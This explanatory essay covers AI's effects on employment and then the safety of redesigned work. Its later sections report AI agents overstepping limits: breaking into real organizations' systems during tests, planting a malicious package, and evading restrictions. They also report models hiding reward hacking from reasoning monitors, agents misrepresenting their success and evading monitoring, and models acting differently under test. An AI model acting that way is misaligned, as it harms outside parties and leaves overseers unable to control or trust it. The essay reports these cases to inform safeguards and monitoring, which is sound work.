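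The same method can also exaggerate job losses, because a machine can match a worker without displacing anyone. In Fukui, women lost jobs at the silk factories that closed, not at those that bought power looms, so a forecaster who looked only at the factories with the machines would have missed the losses.

Two well-known estimates of automation risk show how much the result depends on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the work of individual workers. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other machine-learning researchers judged whether machines could do 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended these judgements to 702 occupations using traits such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. In 2016 Melanie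 Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers did and put the share at high risk at 9 percent.

Suppose the statistical model rates an occupation with 100 clerks as 95 percent likely to be automatable. All 100 count as being at high risk. If a survey finds that 80 of them spend half their time with customers, and those 80 fall below the threshold for high risk, only 20 count. The lower figure better reflects what clerks do, but it can understate job losses. If software took over the other half of those 80 clerks' work, their employer might need 40 fewer clerks, even though none of the 80 counted as being at high risk.

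Both estimates measured whether machines could do existing tasks, which mostly concerns quality and scope. Neither was a forecast of unemployment, though many people read the 47 percent as one. The estimates also left out redesigns that would make the tasks unnecessary and the time employers would take to act.

### Exposure and employment

Later researchers mostly measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could affect. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time needed by at least half without reducing quality. They estimated that about 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half.

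Exposure alone does not reveal even the direction of the change in employment. If half of a job's tasks take half as long, each unit of work needs 75 percent of the old hours. Assume that labour is the only cost and that the price falls in proportion. If ε measures how strongly customers respond to price, total hours become

0.75^(1−ε)

times what they were. With ε at 0.5, hours fall by 13 percent. With ε at 1 they stay the same, and with ε at 2 they rise by a third. Cheap yarn had this last effect on hand weavers in the eighteenth century.

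Records of how people use AI at work show more directly what employers have changed. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a measure of exposure to AI that combines what language models could do with what people use Claude for at work, giving more weight to tasks that Claude does with little human help. People used Claude for only a fraction of the tasks that language models could do. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, but some signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people into exposed occupations.

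In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a clearer effect on young workers. In payroll records from a large American firm, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. They compared workers within the same companies, so a general slump at technology firms cannot explain the result. A company might still have cut junior programmers for other reasons, such as having hired too many during the pandemic.

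These findings are compatible because a graduate who never gets a programming job and stays at university does not count as unemployed, and a company that stops hiring can shrink without dismissing anyone. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, employment halves in under seven years. The number of American horses fell in a similar way, with breeders raising far fewer colts years before most farms gave up their teams.

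Both studies describe the effects of earlier models. Agents can now complete many more freelance projects, and employment figures take time to reflect this.

### Two views from November 2026

On 10 November 2026, two groups of researchers published very different expectations. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects what it calls a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

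Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland's group calculates that AI has sped up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. At the bottom of METR's range, the factor would be about 1.2.

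In August, the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either the model or the measurement may be wrong. For example, if METR is ten times as likely to report such a speed-up when it is real as when it is not, its report should raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4 percent to about 29 percent. Lifland and colleagues do have other evidence. Extending a chart of how much research work Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. But much of this evidence comes from one company, and people often misjudge how much faster a tool makes them.

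Their record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in their earlier scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. Since then, their forecast dates have moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

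Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials take years, so patients will not benefit much earlier unless someone changes how trials work. They criticize people who point out such a bottleneck and stop there, and want researchers to ask how to remove it.

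The two groups disagree on one important point about quality. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, the AI researcher the other group expects in 2027 will come later.

Otherwise, one view is mostly about when AI will be able to do the work, and the other about when organizations will change. If AI could do all white-collar work in 2027, that would settle quality and scope for offices, but not when a hospital or a tax authority would stop employing people. Kapoor and colleagues give no date by which organizations will have changed, which makes their view harder to prove wrong. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical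 work lags decades behind invention. That claim is easier to test, but it covers only some jobs.

The forecasts conflict most directly over the AI companies themselves. These companies understand the technology, own the computers and can reorganize without asking a regulator, so they should be able to redesign work and replace workers quickly. If AI is better than the best human researchers by the end of 2027 and these companies still employ as many researchers as before, organizations must slow replacement more than the AI Futures Project assumes.

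### Whether AI can shorten the redesign

Electrification took time because engineers had to gain experience one factory at a time. AI could greatly shorten such delays. An agent can read a company's procedures, suggest a new order of steps, write the software that connects them and test it on last year's records. Once one company has a good design, an AI model can learn it and help thousands of other companies at once. The startup trial suggests that such knowledge is scarce and valuable.

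Other parts of a redesign involve waiting for people or physical processes. Suppose a change takes ten years, with six spent working out what to do and four spent on construction, permits and negotiations with staff. If AI does the working out ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 4.6. Doing it a hundred times as fast would save only about another six months. Going much faster would require shortening the other four years, as Kapoor and colleagues want to do for clinical trials.

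The proportions differ greatly between kinds of work. A software company has few permits to wait for and little equipment to scrap, because agents run on computers it already owns or rents. A hospital is more constrained by its patients, licences and buildings. Workers may also refuse a new arrangement, as the weavers in Madras did when their managers wanted them to mind more looms.

AI can also speed up replacement by making the old way of working less competitive. In the factory example, the owner kept the old plant because the new one saved $20 a unit in running costs but required $25 a unit in repayments. If the saving had been $60, the owner would have scrapped the old plant at once, even though it still worked. A large enough advantage can make redesign and replacement much faster than they were for electric motors, but it has to lower the cost of finished work, not just raise a test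 score.

A drop-in worker, meaning an AI agent that could take over a whole office job as it stands, would avoid most of the redesign. The change from water to steam power is a precedent, and so is the quick disappearance of horses from towns. If such agents become possible, the forty years that factory electrification took will be a poor guide to when workers will be displaced. Companies would still gain more by reorganizing, but many people could lose their jobs before that happened.

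### Signs to watch

Total employment is one of the last figures to move, so a forecaster needs earlier ones. The historical cases suggest several.

- Hiring and training: employers usually stop adding to a workforce before they reduce it. Fewer entry-level posts and fewer applicants for professional courses would be the equivalent of fewer colts.
- Pay: hand weavers' earnings collapsed more than ten years before their numbers fell. Falling pay in an occupation whose headcount is steady is a warning.
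- The awkward remainder: farmers kept horses as long as tractors could not do one important job. It is worth knowing which tasks still force an employer to keep a person, and whether that list is getting shorter.
- The cost of finished work: this includes checking, correction and failed attempts.
- New firms: they have no old plant or staff to protect, so they adopt a new arrangement early. If they produce as much as older competitors with far fewer people, and then take their customers, the losses will appear at the older firms.
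- Changes to the work itself: examples are clients who accept files that only software will read, and regulators who approve a procedure with no human step. Such changes suggest that redesign has begun, even if the number of jobs has not yet changed.

Different combinations of these signs suggest different causes of delay. If agents pass harder tests every month while employers keep hiring for the same posts, the delay probably comes from scope, redesign or replacement. If new firms need half the staff and older ones do not change, replacement is the more likely cause, and the delay can end quickly in a recession, when weak firms close and the survivors have a reason to cut costs.

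## Keeping redesigned work safe

People and animals prevent many accidents in the course of other work. A hand weaver noticed broken threads, and a clerk copying figures might query one that looked wrong. Employers rarely list this as a task, so a machine that takes over only the listed work may leave it undone. Mills eventually fitted looms with devices that stopped them when a thread broke, and computing rooms had separate staff to check results. In those trades a missed fault usually spoiled some cloth or a table of figures, but it could kill someone when engines replaced horses on the roads.

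### What the horse had been doing

A cart horse followed the road, slowed down in a crowd and normally refused to walk into a wall or a ditch. On a familiar route it could bring a cart home while the driver slept. A car kept going until its driver steered or braked, so a motorist had to watch for the hazards the horse would have noticed as well as those the carter would have, while travelling several times as fast.

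Horses were dangerous too, because they panicked and bolted. In *From Horse Power to Horsepower* (2007), the planning researcher Eric Morris reports that horses and horse-drawn vehicles killed 200 people in New York in 1900, or about 6 per 100,000 residents. In 1930 motor vehicles killed about 25 per 100,000 Americans. This is a rough comparison between one city and a whole country, and Americans travelled much further in 1930, but cars clearly did not make the roads safer at first.

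Britain first responded by requiring a person to keep watch. An 1865 law required a steam vehicle on a public road to have a crew of at least three, one of whom walked ahead with a red flag. It also limited speeds to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. These rules restored the missing lookout but took away most of the machine's advantage. Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896.

American safeguards arrived separately, over more than sixty years.

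- Road rules: New York City adopted a short traffic code in 1903.
- Licences: Massachusetts and Missouri began to license drivers in 1903, but South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954.
- Signals: Cleveland installed an electric traffic signal in 1914.
- Vehicle standards: Congress passed a law in 1966 that led to national safety standards, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968.

Federal figures show how road deaths changed over the same period.

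| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,300 | 24.1 |
| 1937 | 37,800 | 14.0 |
| 1966 | 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | 40,900 | 1.3 |

The risk of death per mile driven in the United States fell by about 95 percent between 1921 and 2023. But Americans drove so much more that yearly deaths quadrupled before they began to fall. The same could happen with AI agents. If their rate of serious errors halves while people use them ten times as much, the number of serious errors rises fivefold.

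It is hard to tell which safeguard did most to reduce the death rate per mile. The rate fell by a factor of about 4.4 between 1921 and 1966, before national vehicle standards, and by about the same factor between 1966 and 2023. Better roads, better medical care and more experienced drivers also helped. The standards may still have mattered a great deal, since progress might have slowed without them once the easiest improvements had been made, as they probably were early on.

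### Three places for a safeguard

Road safety measures changed the driver, the vehicle or the road. Safety measures for AI agents fall into similar groups.

| Where the safeguard is | On the road | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| In the performer | Driving lessons and tests | Instructions and training |
| In the machine | Brakes and seat belts | Built-in limits, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions |
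| In the surroundings | Signals and crash barriers | Restricted access, or isolation from the internet |

The top two rows can look alike for an AI agent, because it takes the performer's place and is also a machine. They differ in that training changes what the agent tends to do, while a built-in limit stops an action whatever the agent has decided.

Training applies wherever an agent works, but it makes bad actions less likely without ruling them out. Isolation does not depend on the agent's judgement, but someone has to set it up correctly, and an isolated agent cannot do work that needs the internet. Using several safeguards together is much safer than relying on one. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

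### Agents that attacked real systems

Anthropic tested its Claude models' hacking skills with two of the three missing, and the models broke into the computer systems of three real organizations. It disclosed the break-ins in July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and found a fourth case in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

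Each exercise gave the model a fictional target and secret information to find. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had also turned off the filters that normally come with its products, as is standard in such tests. The only remaining safeguards were the model's training and its instructions, which did not specify which systems it could attack.

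Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that the internet they could see was a simulation. It revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which says the company relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The assessment faults the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for pursuing their tasks recklessly.

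Better information could stop some models more easily than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it because the names matched and the network could reach it. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clues suggesting that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often, so a clearer instruction might have prevented that incident.

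Claude Mythos 5, which had placed a malicious package in a public software repository, was much harder to stop. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped during the real incident after concluding that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

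Managers often leave gaps in an employee's instructions and expect the employee to ask about anything odd. Even so, professional security testers normally receive a written list of permitted targets. The models had no such list, and they worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a reply from a person. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. A human contractor could have stopped work. A designer who treats an agent like an employee may forget to give it the way to stop and the person to ask that it needs.

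Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. It has since hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners and added monitors that can block an action as it happens. In tests, the monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Better training also seems to help. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models took such an action only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so they might behave better or worse on a real network.

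Isolation is not always possible, though, because an agent that compares suppliers or books travel needs the internet to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

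### Barriers that people respect

In October, Anthropic reported milder cases from its tests and its own use of Claude. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. Сизов (2026) reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that one agent had sent the Philadelphia police false information about a murder.

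Many barriers on the internet are probably weak because they only had to deal with people. A person who meets a fee usually pays it or leaves, and a person who opens a police form knows that an officer may act on it. Few visitors would spend hours looking for a way around, and site owners relied on this restraint without having to list it as a safeguard. An agent, however, can quickly try many routes to get one fact it needs for a task.

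Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also covers the decision. Сизов reports that Anthropic acknowledged its safety training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. A drop-in office worker would need these skills most.

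### Teams of agents that checked less

Copying the way an office divides its work can create another gap. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single Claude agents and to teams of nine, with one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decided which fictional hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a patient with untreated sepsis would die.

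The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the total budget of $100,000 would pay for treating only 14. Treating 27, enough to reach 95 percent, would raise the average to at least $1,445 per patient.

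Teams often made less safe choices than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs, or about 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on only one task, would not have predicted these results.

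Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they found it. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and an AI model judged which behaviours occurred. The same behaviours explained the gap much less well on the news task.

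The experiment does not show that the agents learned this tendency from human writing. A simpler explanation is that each programmer was responsible for one part of the program and stayed within it. A good agent should usually do this, since changing other people's work without permission can also cause harm.

The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team.

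| Change | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| A group chat | 13 |
| A safety document, written before the manager divided the work | 15 |
| A safety lead with authority to change any part of the program | 26 |
| Both the document and the lead | 32 |

The gain from the group chat was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider safety. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system. Combining a document with a lead was the most reliable approach on the news task too, although it only partly closed the gap for one model. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect in a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals.

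These gains cost money because a program that catches more sepsis patients also spends more on treatment. All the agents were versions of Claude, so other models may respond differently. Still, a single agent gained nearly as much as a team with a safety lead. A company that splits work among agents because it organized its human staff that way should check whether one agent can do the whole job.

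### Reasoning that people can read

Some human habits are worth keeping for safety even if a machine could work without them. For example, many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. A model might work faster if it reasoned in a form people could not read, but its overseers would lose a chance to catch a bad plan before the model carried it out.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one AI model read the reasoning of another that was writing software. The monitor looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. It could catch far more reward hacking by reading the reasoning than by watching only the model's actions and results. The monitor could be less capable than the model it watched.

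Penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating is an obvious next step, but it may make cheating harder to detect without reducing it. Google accidentally did something like this in a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on the new Gemini, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the full report. Words related to cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

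If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26 percent more at the end, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

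A model's reasoning may become less honest even if training doesn't reward or penalize it directly. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes small experiments in which penalizing a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated also removed the admission from its reasoning. The effect may be weaker in commercial training, which is much more complex than these experiments.

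Reasoning that looks honest can also be wrong. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the attack was happening in a simulation. Monitors that judged the actions themselves did better in that case. Readable reasoning is worth keeping as one source of evidence, but an overseer also has to see what the agent did.

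### Testing the whole process

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Tests of redesigned work therefore need to cover the whole process, including the people who receive the agent's output. A company first needs to know which problems the old worker prevented. In the invented example below, a clerk's official job is to enter suppliers' bills and pay them.

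| What the clerk notices | What could replace the clerk's check | Where the safeguard is |
|---|---|---|
| A figure is unreadable | An instruction to leave it blank and ask | Performer |
| A payment is far larger than usual | A limit on what the agent can pay without approval | Machine |
| A supplier's bank details have changed | A rule that a person phones the supplier first | Surroundings |

The unreadable figure matters because an agent in an earlier experiment invented numbers for bills it could not read. Managers could find such checks by asking clerks what had recently made them stop, and by looking through old corrections and queries. Clerks may not think to mention checks that have become habits. Running the old and new processes side by side for a few months would reveal some of these, because the clerks would stop bills that the agent had paid.

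The company could also plant faulty bills and count how many the new process paid. Even if the process caught all of 50 planted bills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent, the company would need to plant about 300 faulty bills and see the process catch every one.

Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A test can therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. Planting faults in ordinary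 work, where nothing marks them as a test, should reduce this problem.

### The price of removing a check

A company saves money by removing a human check, but some faults then get through. The check is worth its cost if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a fault, d is the share of faults that the check catches, L is the average loss from a fault that gets through and c is the cost of one check.

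Data from real work gives a rough idea of p for programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. Such claims are a particular problem for a company that has stopped checking the work itself and relies on the agent to report that someone else has checked it.

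Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a year, and 2 percent of them have a fault. Checking a session costs $5 and catches 80 percent of faults. Checking every session costs $50,000 a year and stops 160 of the 200 faults, so it saves money if the average fault would cost more than about $310.

That average can be hard to measure, because rare disasters may account for most of it. If 999 faults in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $1,100 and the checks prevent losses of about $176,000 a year. But in about 82 percent of years, none of the 200 faults costs $1 million. In such a year, removing the checks saves $50,000 and adds only $16,000 in losses, so a one-year trial would probably look like a success.
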